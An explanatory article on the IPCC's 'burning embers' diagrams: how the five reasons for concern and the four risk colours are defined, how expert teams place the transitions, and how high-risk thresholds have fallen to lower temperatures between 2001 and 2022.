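# The IPCC "burning embers" diagrams: showing climate risk that rises with warming, and whether AI risk could be shown the same way

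## What the burning embers diagram shows and how to read it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses coloured vertical bars in its burning embers diagrams to show how the risks of climate change grow as the world warms. The vertical axis shows temperature. Each bar, or ember, represents one risk or group of risks and changes from white through yellow and red to purple as the risk rises. The IPCC is the United Nations body that has reviewed climate change research since 1988. Working scientists assess the published research, and the panel issues their findings in large assessment reports every six to eight years. The first embers appeared in the Third Assessment Report, in 2001. The latest full set is in the Sixth (2021–2023), and the Seventh is in preparation.

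The figure grew out of a phrase in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in 1992. Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, commits them to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". They should do this soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to stay secure and economic development to continue sustainably. The article doesn't define "dangerous" or set a limit on temperature or greenhouse gas concentrations.

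Science cannot supply that definition alone. Two governments can accept the same projection of sea level and still disagree about how much rise is too much, because one has dykes and the money to raise them while the other governs a chain of atolls. In its 2001 synthesis report, the IPCC called such decisions "value judgments determined through socio-political processes" and said that the sciences contribute evidence to them. IPCC (2007) added that choosing which vulnerabilities count as "key" also involves value judgements. The panel therefore presented the evidence and left governments to decide how much was too much. *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the Third Assessment Report grouped the evidence under five "reasons for concern" and showed in a diagram how each one rises with temperature.

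### The five reasons for concern

The IPCC kept five bars because, in its 2001 view, no single indicator such as money could capture everything at stake. O’Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, the 2022 chapter that holds the current set, retain the same five categories:

- Unique and threatened systems are those with a small geographical range and features found nowhere else. Coral reefs are the standard case. In 2015 and 2016, half the coral on shallow reefs across the northern and central two-thirds of the Great Barrier Reef died.
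- Extreme weather events covers harm to health, livelihoods, property and ecosystems from heatwaves, heavy rain, drought, wildfire and coastal flooding. The Russian heatwave of 2010 is an example.
- Distribution of impacts concerns who bears the harm. Studies project that climate change will put 8 to 80 million more people at risk of hunger, nearly 80% of them in Africa and Asia.
- Global aggregate impacts adds up the harm worldwide in one measure, such as money, lives or species. By one such count, more than 10% of species become endangered at about 1.6°C of warming and more than 20% at about 2.1°C.
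- Large-scale singular events are big, abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, often called tipping points, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet.

The five categories overlap, so readers cannot add the bars together. For example, human-caused warming worsened the 2007 drought in southern Africa, which led to acute food shortages in Lesotho. The drought belongs under both extreme weather and harm that falls on poor people. Since 2014 the IPCC has also drawn embers for narrower subjects, such as wildfire, heat deaths or the risks to a single region.

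### Risk and its four levels

*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance note for the panel's authors, defines risk as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems". When the harm comes from the climate itself, risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is the damaging event or trend, exposure is the people and things in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they are harmed. With flooding, the hazard is how often the river floods and how high. Exposure depends on the shape of the land and what people have built there, and vulnerability depends on how well they designed and maintained it and whether anyone gets a warning. Damage can fall even while floods become more frequent, and Reisinger and colleagues note that river management has reduced flood risk in many parts of the world.

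The diagram's vertical axis shows only warming, which stands in for the hazards. The experts who place the colours take exposure and vulnerability into account when judging the risk. For the five reasons for concern in the Sixth Assessment Report, they assumed low to no adaptation, meaning that people keep making small, local, piecemeal adjustments, much as they do now. This assumption affects where the colours change. For heat-related deaths, one study that O'Neill and colleagues cite puts the transition from moderate to high risk at about 1.5°C in a world that adapts poorly and at 1.8°C in one that adapts better.

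The colours correspond to four levels, for which O’Neill and colleagues give these criteria:

| Colour | Risk level | What the experts must find |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | No associated impacts that researchers can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | Impacts that researchers can both detect and attribute to climate change, with at least medium confidence |
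| Red | High | Severe and widespread impacts that rate high on at least one of the criteria for key risks |
| Purple | Very high | Very high risk of severe impacts that are largely irreversible, or come from persistent hazards, and to which people or ecosystems have limited ability to adapt |

The "criteria for key risks" are the magnitude of the harm, its likelihood, its timing and the ability to respond to it. Experts weigh these criteria when assigning yellow as well as red.

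The levels are defined by different criteria, so they are not equal steps on one scale, and red cannot be read as "twice" yellow. White and yellow depend mainly on whether researchers can separate an effect of climate change from other influences. White therefore does not mean safe, since harm can occur before anyone can trace it to climate change. Red depends on how severe and widespread the impacts are, and purple also depends on whether the damage can be undone or adapted to.

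The colours blend between one risk level and the next. Each blend is a risk transition, and experts give it a start temperature, an end temperature and usually a median, where the colour has changed by half. (The next section explains how they arrive at these temperatures.) O’Neill and colleagues sometimes describe a transition as a process that begins, passes through its median and completes, which suggests that risk itself rises gradually. They also sometimes describe it as a best estimate with a lower and an upper estimate around it, which suggests that experts are unsure of the temperature at which the risk level changes. The blend reflects both, and a reader cannot tell from the shading how much of it comes from each.

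Each transition has a confidence level: low, medium, high or very high. These terms come from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. According to *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, a summary of that note by the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), the rating is based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. It also depends on agreement, so high confidence means robust evidence on which experts largely agree. Confidence levels describe the state of knowledge and have no percentages attached. For findings with a calculated probability, the IPCC uses separate terms, such as "very likely" for at least 90%.

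Confidence also depends on how much a statement asserts. Reisinger and colleagues point out that authors may have high confidence that further warming will increase a risk but only medium confidence in how much it will increase.

### The extreme-weather ember, from bottom to top

Zero on the axis is the average temperature of 1850–1900, which approximates pre-industrial conditions. The extreme-weather ember is white from 0 to 0.5°C.

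The bar starts to turn yellow at 0.5°C and finishes at 0.7°C. The experts also put the median at 0.5°C, so the bar is half yellow almost as soon as the change starts. They have very high confidence in this placement because it rests on observations. Warming reached roughly 0.5°C in the 1980s, when researchers could first detect global-scale changes in some extremes, particularly heat. By 0.7°C, in the 1990s and 2000s, the evidence was much stronger.

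The transition from yellow to red, where impacts become severe and widespread, runs from 1.0°C to 1.5°C, with a median of 1.2°C and high confidence. As examples of such impacts, O'Neill and colleagues cite the 2010 Amazon drought, the 2013 heatwave in eastern China, tropical cyclone Harvey in 2017 and the simultaneous heatwaves in Europe, North America and Asia in 2018. One study found that at 1°C of warming, six kinds of extreme event already affected 2.3 times as many people as in pre-industrial conditions. The experts also note that the upper end of the transition would drop from 1.5°C to 1.3°C if they accepted medium confidence, so the width of a colour blend depends partly on the confidence level they choose.

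Above 1.5°C the bar is red. The transition to purple starts at 1.8°C, reaches its median at 2.0°C and ends at 2.5°C, with medium confidence. Heat that would have struck once in 50 years without human influence becomes 13.9 times more likely at 2°C, striking about once every three to four years. The risk of simultaneous harvest failures in several of the world's main grain regions rises disproportionately between 1.5°C and 2°C. The transition to purple is the least secure part of the ember, and medium confidence seems a fair label for it. O'Neill and colleagues find clear evidence of very high risk from wildfire, marine heatwaves and heatwaves in the largest cities only at about 3°C (2.7°C for the cities). Their median of 2.0°C relies instead on crop failure and on irreversible damage to ecosystems and health, and it assumes that people adapt little.

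Until the Sixth Assessment Report, authors judged this category mainly by changes in the weather itself. They now also consider evidence on exposure and vulnerability, but O'Neill and colleagues describe it as the smaller body of work. The whole bar therefore remains a better guide to how extremes change than to how well societies will withstand them.

When the IPCC published the ember, it drew a dashed line across the chart at 1.09°C, the average warming for 2011–2020. Using the same methods, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put the average for 2016–2025 at 1.26°C. The old average was just below the midpoint between yellow and red, and the new one is just above it. That difference is small, and the embers use air temperature everywhere, whereas observed averages use water temperature over the sea. The IPCC allows for a mismatch of about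 0.1°C between the two, so the safe reading is that the world is somewhere in the middle of the change to high risk. Forster and colleagues estimate that warming due to human activity alone had reached 1.37°C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that pace it would reach 1.5°C, where the ember is fully red, around 2030.

The colours describe the risk when the world reaches a temperature and stays at or above it, so one hot year does not move the line to the top of the blend. Forster and colleagues put the whole of 2024 at 1.51°C, of which about 0.15°C was natural variation on top of human-caused warming. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C.

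### What a reader cannot infer

Likelihood is only one of the four criteria for rating a risk, so a red bar does not mean that disaster is probable. Reisinger and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "risk" as a synonym for chance. A risk can rate high because the harm would be enormous, even if its probability is low or unknown. Large-scale singular events are the clearest example, since the probability of most of them can't be quantified.

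The embers don't show dates either. Warming might reach 2°C in the 2050s, the 2080s or 2100, depending mainly on emissions, so the IPCC prints a separate graph of possible temperature paths beside the bars. (The estimate of 2030 above came from a measured rate of warming, not from the ember.) Timing does affect the risk ratings in one way, because experts give less weight to harms that take centuries to unfold, unless those harms are very large or irreversible.

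The bar also cannot be read in reverse. If warming passes 1.5°C and later falls back, a period known as overshoot, risk does not simply return to the level shown for the lower temperature, because extinct species and dead reefs do not come back. O'Neill and colleagues left overshoot out of the embers because too few studies existed. They also left out harm from climate policy itself, such as energy crops that take land and water from food production, and new risks that might emerge from several systems interacting. The embers could therefore understate the total risk by an unknown amount.

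The colours in the diagram change gradually with warming. At 1.5°C, the ember for extreme weather has just turned fully red, while the ember for the distribution of impacts is only starting to change from yellow to red. A tenth of a degree more or less warming changes the shade of each ember slightly.

Finally, the colours do not show which risks are acceptable. Reisinger and colleagues treat whether a risk is manageable, intolerable or existential as a matter of individual or collective values. The colours still depend partly on values, since somebody has to decide what counts as "severe", but the IPCC does not mark any level as the dangerous one. O'Neill and colleagues add that the temperature at which warming becomes dangerous depends on who or what is at risk. When they wrote, at about 1.1°C of warming, low-lying coastal communities in the tropics were already suffering severe impacts,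 although three of the five global embers were still yellow or paler at that level.

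## How experts decide where the colours change

IPCC authors have to judge where yellow turns to red, because no instrument can measure the temperature at which harm becomes "severe and widespread". They weigh together different kinds of results. One study may give the loss of maize at 2°C and another the share of species in danger at 3°C. In 2001 the authors made these choices by talking them over in meetings. By 2022 they were writing down private estimates before a facilitator brought them together for discussion.

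### Consensus in chapter meetings, 2001 to 2014

A single chapter team drew the first embers for the Third Assessment Report. *Burning Embers* (2020), by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, reviews how that team and its successors worked. The researchers draw partly on their own experience of IPCC assessments since 2001, which gives them inside knowledge but also means they are judging some of their own work.

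The 2001 team read the published studies, debated them at author meetings and adjusted the result after experts and governments had commented on drafts. They sorted warming into broad, overlapping bands: small (about 2°C), medium (2–4°C) and large (above 3°C). They kept no systematic record of why a colour changed where it did. They used global temperature for the axis because researchers could link it to both impact studies and greenhouse gas concentrations. With that axis, however, the bars could not show that slower warming gives people more time to adapt.

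For the Fourth Assessment Report (2007), a team of nineteen, only two of whom had worked on the 2001 chapter, named seven criteria for judging risk: the magnitude of the impacts, their timing, whether they persist or can be reversed, the potential for adaptation, how unevenly the harm falls, how likely it is (and how confident researchers are about that), and the importance of the system at risk. The team applied the first six and left the last to policymakers because they considered it a question of values.

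The 2007 report appeared without an updated diagram after a dispute over how much judgement the figure involved. The new version came out later in a journal paper, which argued that the judgements were robust and comparable with those of 2001 because they had passed three rounds of IPCC review. Although review can catch a missed study or an unsupported claim, it cannot show that nineteen other people would have put the colours in the same place.

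For the Fifth Assessment Report (2014), the chapter team first placed the transitions from the literature, as before. Meanwhile, authors across the whole impacts volume identified 102 "key risks", meaning potentially severe risks to which people or ecosystems have limited ability to adapt. The chapter team grouped these into eight categories, matched the categories to the five reasons for concern, and used the result to confirm or revise its first placements. Readers could now trace an ember back to risks that specialists on food, health or oceans had flagged. The team still settled the final placements by consensus, because the list of risks could not by itself determine the temperatures at which the colours should change.

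The 2014 team also attached a confidence level to each transition for the first time. They had high confidence in the change from white to yellow for extreme weather events, because a growing number of studies had found impacts and traced them to climate change. They had only medium confidence for large-scale singular events, because the timing of ice-sheet loss was very uncertain.

### Private estimates, then discussion: the 2019 land report

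Other fields had long used more formal methods of collecting expert opinion. Doctors use expert elicitation, a set procedure for gathering and combining judgements, when there are too few trials to settle a clinical question. *Review of SEE guidelines* (SEE stands for structured expert elicitation) also lists guidance for food safety, ecology and environmental protection. Two of these methods shaped the IPCC's 2019 special report on climate change and land.

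In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, without needing to meet. An organiser shares the group's answers, the experts revise their own, and after several rounds the organiser combines the final answers statistically. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), about six to ten experts also give private estimates first, but then meet under a trained facilitator, see one another's answers and argue until they agree on a probability distribution for the unknown quantity.

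The land report's authors combined the two. Hurlbert, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Risk management and decision-making in relation to sustainable development Supplementary Material*, publish the evidence tables and results, and Zommers and colleagues fill in how the rounds went:

1. Before anyone gave an estimate, the organisers fixed the research question, the rules for choosing experts, the materials and the plan for analysing the answers. Nobody could then change the rules to suit the result.
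2. The team went through more than 300 articles and entered their findings in a shared database, with columns for the impact at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5°C.
3. The experts agreed on cut-offs for each risk level. They counted a risk as moderate, for example, if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land.
4. In the first round, eight authors from different chapters, regions and disciplines each wrote down a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for every transition, with reasons. The organisers removed the names, plotted the spread and showed it to the group.
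5. In the second round, each expert could revise the figures, still anonymously. Most went back to the literature for transitions where they had differed from the others.
6. In the third round, the experts met with a facilitator. One of them presented each ember and the studies behind it, and the group discussed every transition until they agreed.

The experts could not take the temperatures at which the colours change directly from the literature. Many rows in the database have empty temperature columns because the studies did not report impacts by degree of warming. Other rows rely on extrapolation. One study gives a 6% fall in wheat yields for each 1°C of warming, which the table extends linearly to a 24% loss at 4°C. Yields might not fall so evenly, so an expert has to decide how far to trust the 24% figure.

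The cut-offs are also choices, since there is no natural threshold at 1 million people. But a critic can see the number and ask how the ember would look with a different one, which was impossible in 2001 because the discussions were not recorded. Zommers and colleagues still think that the land report should have stated its measures of risk more clearly.

The experts changed their estimates between rounds. For the ember on the stability of food supply, they agreed more closely on the first and last transitions in the second round than in the first. Their estimates for the transition from moderate to high hardly changed, and they settled it only in the meeting. Discussion helped most when the experts had been using the same words for different things. For example, "very high" requires that the ability to adapt is limited, and the range of estimates for that transition narrowed once they agreed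 on what a limit to adaptation was.

They also drew separate embers for two of the standard scenarios of social and economic development. For food security, they put the change from moderate to high risk at 2.5–3.5°C in the scenario where adapting is easier and at 1.3–1.7°C in the one where it is harder. The ranges do not overlap, so the assumption about society affected this ember more than a disagreement over a tenth of a degree could.

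### Adding up scores: the 2019 ocean report

The IPCC's special report on the ocean and ice appeared the same year. In its chapter *Sea Level Rise and Implications for Low-Lying Islands, Coasts and Communities*, Oppenheimer, Glavovic and colleagues (2019) drew embers against sea level instead of temperature. They covered four kinds of place: rich coastal cities, urban atoll islands, large farmed deltas in the tropics and Arctic communities. They scored each place on nine measures. Five describe what raises the risk: the density of people and buildings, the decay of natural buffers such as reefs, flooding, erosion and the spread of salt into soil and groundwater. The other four describe what people do about it: building sea defences, restoring ecosystems, moving people and buildings, and limiting the sinking of the land.

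For the present day, each measure gets a score from 0 to 6, negative if it reduces the risk. For the future, the authors add or subtract up to 3 points for each step up in sea-level rise by 2100, to 43, 84 and then 110 cm. They do this twice, once for a "no-to-moderate" response, in which people adapt little more than now, and once for a "maximum potential" response with minimal financial, social or political barriers. They add the nine scores without weighting to get a total between 0 and 75, and cut-offs every nine or ten points set the colour.

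The atoll islands, for example, score 5 today for the density of people and buildings. The experts add 2 points for a sea level rise of 43 cm, 3 more for 84 cm and another 3 for 110 cm, bringing the total to 13.

| Urban atoll islands | Today | 110 cm, little response | 110 cm, maximum response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of people and buildings | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Decay of natural buffers | 5 | 11 | 11 |
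| Flooding | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| Erosion | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Salt in soil and water | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Sea defences | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Ecosystem restoration | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Relocation | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Limiting subsidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **53** | **43** |
| Risk level | Moderate | Very high | High to very high |

Readers can trace the result to individual scores. Almost all of the benefit of the maximum response comes from relocation, which scores −9. Someone who thinks it is unrealistic to move whole rows of buildings off a crowded atoll can remove that score, and the total goes back up to 52, about where it would be if people did little. Restoration gives no benefit at this level because corals would struggle to keep up with the rising water.

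The authors added a fifth level, "extremely high", beyond purple because scores near the top of the scale describe places already at very high risk where the sea keeps rising. A follow-up paper, *Sea level rise risks and societal adaptation benefits in low-lying coastal areas* (2022), converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100% so that readers can compare how much adaptation lowers the risk in different places.

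How the scores are added up is clearer than how they were chosen. Oppenheimer and colleagues name two main authors for each kind of place, who assigned the scores from published case studies without the separate anonymous rounds used in the land report. The scores are added without weights, so a point of erosion counts the same as a point of flooding. Oppenheimer and colleagues acknowledge that salt in groundwater is not an issue for the big cities, so cities score zero on it and their totals come out lower on a scale built for all nine measures. Zommers and colleagues conclude that the link between the scores and actual risk still needs to be validated.

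### One team for each ember: the Sixth Assessment Report

For the current set of embers, the IPCC went back to the land report's approach. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material*, by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, describes how each of the five reasons for concern had its own team. They planned for five to seven people per team, although their list for unique and threatened systems has ten names. The exercise took four to six weeks.

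Each team began with a briefing, where they agreed which risks belonged to their ember and what level of adaptation to assume. They received definitions, a glossary and tables of studies sorted by warming level, so that nobody's estimate would be worse because they didn't know a relevant paper. They could add papers and were also told to use their wider knowledge.

Each expert then filled in a form alone. For every transition, they wrote down the lowest and highest temperatures they could give with at least medium confidence, and a best estimate that the true value was equally likely to be above or below. The best estimate did not have to be midway between the lowest and highest. Experts gave a confidence level for each figure and, where possible, a reason. In categories that cover several kinds of harm, they estimated only the kinds they knew best.

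The facilitators removed the names from the results, sent them round and called an online meeting, with no second private round. In the meeting, each expert explained their figures openly and tried to act as a "rational impartial observer". This idea comes from SHELF. Experts set aside whose estimate is whose and ask what a reasonable outsider would conclude after hearing everything the group knows. This lets them change their estimates without admitting defeat, and lets the group agree on a range that matches nobody's first answer.

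The experts did not always agree. For the last transition of global aggregate impacts, they could give only a range for the best estimate, 2.7–3.7°C, and the chapter team entered the midpoint in the drawing software. For large-scale singular events, they gave no best estimate for the last transition. Both gaps appear in the table of results but not in the shading of the bars.

### An invented example

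Suppose that five experts judge when a risk to some crop passes from moderate to high. All the figures here are invented. In the private round they write:

| Expert | Lower bound | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0°C | 1.3°C | 1.6°C |
| B | 1.2°C | 1.5°C | 2.0°C |
| C | 1.1°C | 1.4°C | 1.8°C |
| D | 1.5°C | 2.0°C | 2.6°C |
| E | 1.2°C | 1.5°C | 1.9°C |

Four best estimates are close together, but D's is higher. In the meeting, D explains that the studies she trusts most assume that farmers switch early to hardier varieties. The team had agreed to assume little adaptation, so she lowers her figures to 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1°C. The others keep theirs. After some argument, the group settle on a transition that starts at 1.2°C, has its median at 1.5°C and ends at 2.0°C, with medium confidence.

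The bar is therefore plain yellow up to 1.2°C, halfway to red at 1.5°C and plain red from 2.0°C. If the colour shifts evenly between those points, it is a quarter of the way to red at 1.35°C and three quarters of the way at 1.75°C.

Governments would find a narrower range more useful, so suppose the group tries 1.4–1.6°C. Expert A's best estimate now falls outside it, and all five experts had thought the change might come at temperatures outside it. Confidence depends on evidence and agreement, and both are weaker for the narrower claim, so the group would have to lower its confidence rating to low. A wider range of 1.0–2.1°C would include every temperature that any of the experts thought plausible and might justify high confidence, but it would hardly help a government choose between 1.5°C and 2°C. Zommers and colleagues report that the land report's experts faced this trade-off in their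 meeting, and tried to keep each range as narrow, and confidence as high, as possible.

This trade-off between precision and confidence applies to a single transition judged on one body of evidence. Across different risks, the ranges with higher confidence tend to be narrower. Hurlbert and colleagues list 30 transitions for the effects of warming on land and food. The ranges average about 0.4°C wide at high confidence, 0.8°C at medium and 1.1°C at low. Good evidence lets experts be both precise and confident, so a long blend from one colour to the next is often a sign of limited research.

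A blend can also hide disagreement. If three of the invented experts had insisted on 1.2–1.4°C and the other two on 1.8–2.0°C, the group might still have published 1.2–2.0°C, and the bar would look the same as if everyone had agreed.

### Where the judgement can go wrong

People who estimate a number tend to start from one they already have and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Private first rounds protect experts from anchoring on a colleague's figure, but not on the previous report's embers, which IPCC authors have usually seen. In the Sixth Assessment Report, all the experts received tables of studies. These made sure that nobody overlooked important work, but they also gave everyone the same starting point, chosen by the chapter team.

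Pressure from colleagues is a more familiar problem, and the newer procedures handle it clearly better. A junior author can write down 1.8°C without knowing that a famous professor has written 1.2°C. But both formal procedures end in an open meeting, where the experts settle the published figure. The land report at least used a second anonymous round, in which experts could change or defend their estimates before facing the others. Zommers and colleagues say only that these steps "may have" reduced bias, which seems appropriately cautious because nobody ran the same exercise without them for comparison.

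They also recommend an independent moderator who is neither a chapter author nor one of the experts. The Sixth Assessment Report did not follow this advice. All three facilitators belonged to the chapter team, and one of them is listed in three of the five expert teams, one of which she led. The lists include advisers from the facilitation team as well as people who gave estimates. Independence matters because a facilitator decides when to press a dissenter and when to end the discussion.

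The people who judge the literature are largely the people who have just summarised it. A specialist who has spent three years writing up the damage from heatwaves may well find heatwaves alarming, or may be attached to a conclusion already in the chapter. The usual reply is that nobody else knows the evidence well enough. The choice of specialists also matters. All six members of the team for large-scale singular events came from the IPCC's physical science group, as did four of the five for extreme weather. They are well placed to judge when an ice sheet might give way or how often a heatwave will return. But red and purple also depend on how badly people are hurt and how well they can cope, and the teams had much less expertise on those questions. Zommers and colleagues cite evidence that mixed groups often judge better than uniform ones, and they wanted more diversity even in the 2019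 reports.

The most serious gap is that nobody checks the experts against known outcomes. The Classical Model, a third established method of elicitation, is built around such a check. Experts first answer calibration questions whose answers only the organisers know. Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out two measures of performance, statistical accuracy and information. If an expert gives ranges that should contain the truth nine times out of ten and they contain it only five times, the expert is overconfident and scores badly on accuracy. Experts score better on information when their ranges are narrower, so nobody can score well by always giving very wide ranges. The organisers then combine the experts' answers to the real question, giving more weight to those who scored well.

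| Method | Private estimates | Discussion among experts | How the group reaches one answer | Check against known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Several rounds | No | Statistical combination | No |
| SHELF | One round | Yes | Agreement on a combined distribution | No |
| Classical Model | One round | No | Average weighted by performance | Yes |
| Land report, 2019 | Two rounds | Yes | Consensus | No |
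| Sixth Assessment Report | One round | Yes | Consensus | No |

Calibration would be awkward for the embers because "high" risk is a matter of definition, so nobody can record the true temperature at which a risk became high. The IPCC could still test its experts on measurable quantities in the same field, such as crop losses in a year whose figures they have not seen. Researchers have already used expert elicitation for such quantities, including future sea-level rise. Bad scores would be a reason to widen the ranges, though good scores would not prove that an expert draws the line for "severe" in the right place.

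Zommers and colleagues note that reviews of elicitation have found no single best method, and that IPCC authors work with little money, short meetings and colleagues spread across time zones. They suggest combining the two experiments of 2019, so that experts score the separate drivers of risk, as in the ocean report, over several anonymous rounds, as in the land report. A cheaper check would be to give two separate teams the same studies and compare their embers. No IPCC procedure has yet included this check, so nobody knows how much a transition's position depends on who was on the team.

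For extreme heat, *Quantifying uncertainty in aggregated climate change risk assessments* (2021) systematically varies the judgements behind the ember to see how they affect the result. It broadly supports the IPCC's placement of high risk, but concludes that some subjective choices are unavoidable, beginning with the choice of categories. It argues that if the IPCC split extreme weather into one ember for temperature and another for rainfall, the two would probably look very different.

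Structured judgement can put crop yields, deaths and extinctions on one scale when no model covers them all, and it can leave a record of the reasons. When a team puts a median at 1.5°C, a government learns what those experts concluded from the studies they had, using their definition of severe harm and their assumption about adaptation, but the experts' agreement is not evidence that they were right.

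## How high risk moved to lower temperatures, 2001 to 2022

IPCC authors have set the colours of the five main embers five times. On every ember, the change from yellow to red now comes at a lower temperature than it did in 2001. The drop ranges from about 0.9°C for extreme weather to about 3.5°C for large-scale singular events, such as the loss of an ice sheet.

The table shows where each diagram placed the transition from moderate to high risk, in °C above pre-industrial, with the median in brackets where one was published. *Assessing dangerous climate change*, a 2009 journal paper by Smith, Schneider and colleagues, is the source for the first two columns and contains the diagram missing from the Fourth Assessment Report. The paper measured warming from 1990, and the 2014 diagram measured it from the 1986–2005 average. Both baselines were estimated at the time to be about 0.6°C warmer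 than the late nineteenth century, so the table adds 0.6°C. The other columns follow O’Neill and colleagues, except for three figures from the IPCC's summaries for policymakers: extreme weather in 2014 and 2018, and the lower bound for singular events in 2018.

| Reason for concern | 2001 | 2009 | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 1.6–2.6 | Starts just above 0.6, darker red from about 1.6 | About 1.6 | About 1.5 | 0.7–1.2 (0.9) |
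| Extreme weather events | 1.6–2.6 | Red starts just below 1.6 | About 1.6 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 (1.2) |
| Distribution of impacts | 2.6–3.6 | 1.6–2.6 | 1.6–2.6 | 1.5–2.0 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Global aggregate impacts | 2.6–3.6 | No higher than just above 2.6 | About 3.6 | 1.5–2.5 | 1.5–2.5 (2.0) |
| Large-scale singular events | About 5.5 | Red starts at about 3.1 | 1.6–3.6 | 1.0–2.5 | 1.5–2.5 (2.0) |

The 2009 entries are rougher than the rest because Smith and colleagues mostly described where red begins and seldom gave both a start and an end for the transition.

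### Two big drops

High risk moved to lower temperatures in all five embers in 2009 and again in 2018. In the other two revisions, it stayed at the same temperature or moved to a higher one in most of the embers.

For the first drop, Zommers and colleagues cite a study in which the average midpoint of the five yellow-to-red transitions fell from 2.85°C in 2001 to 1.5°C in the 2009 update. These figures seem to be relative to 1990, since most of the 2009 transitions in the table lie above 1.5°C. If so, they would be about 3.45°C and 2.1°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The drop is 1.35°C from either baseline. Roughly a third of it comes from singular events, whose transition fell by more than 2°C.

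In 2018, *Global Warming of 1.5°C* lowered the transition to high risk the most for aggregate impacts, from about 3.6°C to a range centred on 2.0°C. It also put the midpoint for singular events below 2°C, compared with about 5.5°C in 2001.

The Sixth Assessment Report changed the start of red (high risk) very little, except for unique and threatened systems, where it fell from about 1.5°C to 0.9°C, a temperature the world had already passed. Most of the report's other changes were higher up the bars. The Fifth Assessment Report in 2014 left purple (very high risk) off most embers because there were too few studies, but by 2022 all five had it. For singular events, the 2018 special report placed very high risk above 5°C, and the Sixth Assessment Report lowered it to 2.5–4°C, with low confidence.

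### Transitions that stayed put or rose

Zommers and colleagues (2020) found that the embers for unique and threatened systems and for the distribution of impacts had been fairly stable across several reports. New research still gave authors more confidence in where they had placed these embers. For example, studies between 2007 and 2014 showed how warming and ocean acidification together wear down coral over the long term. The 2022 report then changed the ember for unique and threatened systems.

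The temperature for high risk from extreme weather rose slightly in 2014, from just below 1.6°C, where Smith and colleagues had started red, to about 1.6°C. Zommers and colleagues suggest that the later authors had clearer criteria and were more exact about temperature.

The high-risk threshold for aggregate impacts rose further in 2014, by as much as 1°C on the published figures. Smith and colleagues had warned that this threshold was hard to place because it depends on whether one counts money or people. Economic estimates pointed to a start just above 2.6°C, but Smith and colleagues thought counts of people harmed could justify a lower one. The 2014 threshold was based on economic losses and on studies that found widespread damage to species at about 3.5°C. Much of the 2018 drop on this ember therefore only reversed the 2014 rise.

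The rate at which risk rises with warming has also changed little. Marbaix and colleagues gave each risk level a number, from 0 for undetectable to 3 for very high, and averaged the regional and global embers of the Sixth Assessment. Near 1.5–2°C, the average rises by about one level for each further degree of warming. A UN review of the 2014 embers had found the same rate. Marbaix and colleagues acknowledge that the equal spacing between levels is arbitrary, but both calculations used it.

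### The new evidence

Ice sheets account for the largest fall in the temperature at which high risk begins. The Fourth Assessment Report concluded with medium confidence that 1–4°C of warming above 1990 would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia. That would raise the sea by 4–6 metres or more. Smith and colleagues started red at 2.5°C, the middle of that temperature range. They also noted that the ice sheets were losing ice through fast-flow processes that models at the time did not fully include.

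By 2014, researchers had better evidence about the last interglacial, a warm period about 125,000 years ago. Ice sheets shrank then, although the world was no more than 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. O'Neill and colleagues now estimate that the warming was 0.5–1.5°C and that the sea was probably 5–10 metres higher than today. This evidence doesn't depend on a model of future ice loss, but it is an imperfect guide because changes in the Earth's orbit caused the warmth and heated the planet in a different pattern from today's warming.

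Observations then came from West Antarctica, where much of the ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes downwards inland. As the edge of the ice retreats down the slope, it exposes thicker ice, which flows faster and causes further retreat. Zommers and colleagues cite findings that this process may already have begun.

The placement of the colours also depends on how far ahead the experts look. The 2022 team judged ice sheets mainly by the sea-level rise that a given peak of warming would cause over 2,000 years, which is 2.3–3.1 metres at 1.5°C and 2–6 metres at 2°C. A team that considered only the next 200 years would have found a much smaller rise and might well have started red at a higher temperature. The 2014 team had thought that people could adapt if the ice took roughly a thousand years to melt.

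The 2003 heatwave in Europe led Smith and colleagues to show risk rising at lower temperatures on two embers. It affected the ember for extreme weather because it killed tens of thousands of people and researchers found that greenhouse gases had made it substantially more likely. It affected the ember for the distribution of impacts because rich countries coped worse than experts had assumed. Hurricane Katrina had the same effect on the second ember, although nobody had attributed the storm to climate change. By 2022, physical scientists could say that some heat extremes of the 2010s would have been extremely unlikely without human influence.

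The fall for unique and threatened systems is based on damage that has already happened. After the heatwaves that killed half the coral across much of the Great Barrier Reef, the number of young corals settling there in 2018 was 11% of the long-term average. Arctic sea ice covered 25% less area in August to October of 2010–2019 than in 1979–1988. Biologists have also attributed the first extinctions to climate change, including that of the Bramble Cay melomys, a small Australian rodent. Most of this evidence was not available for the 2014 assessment, since much of the damage and many of the studies came later.

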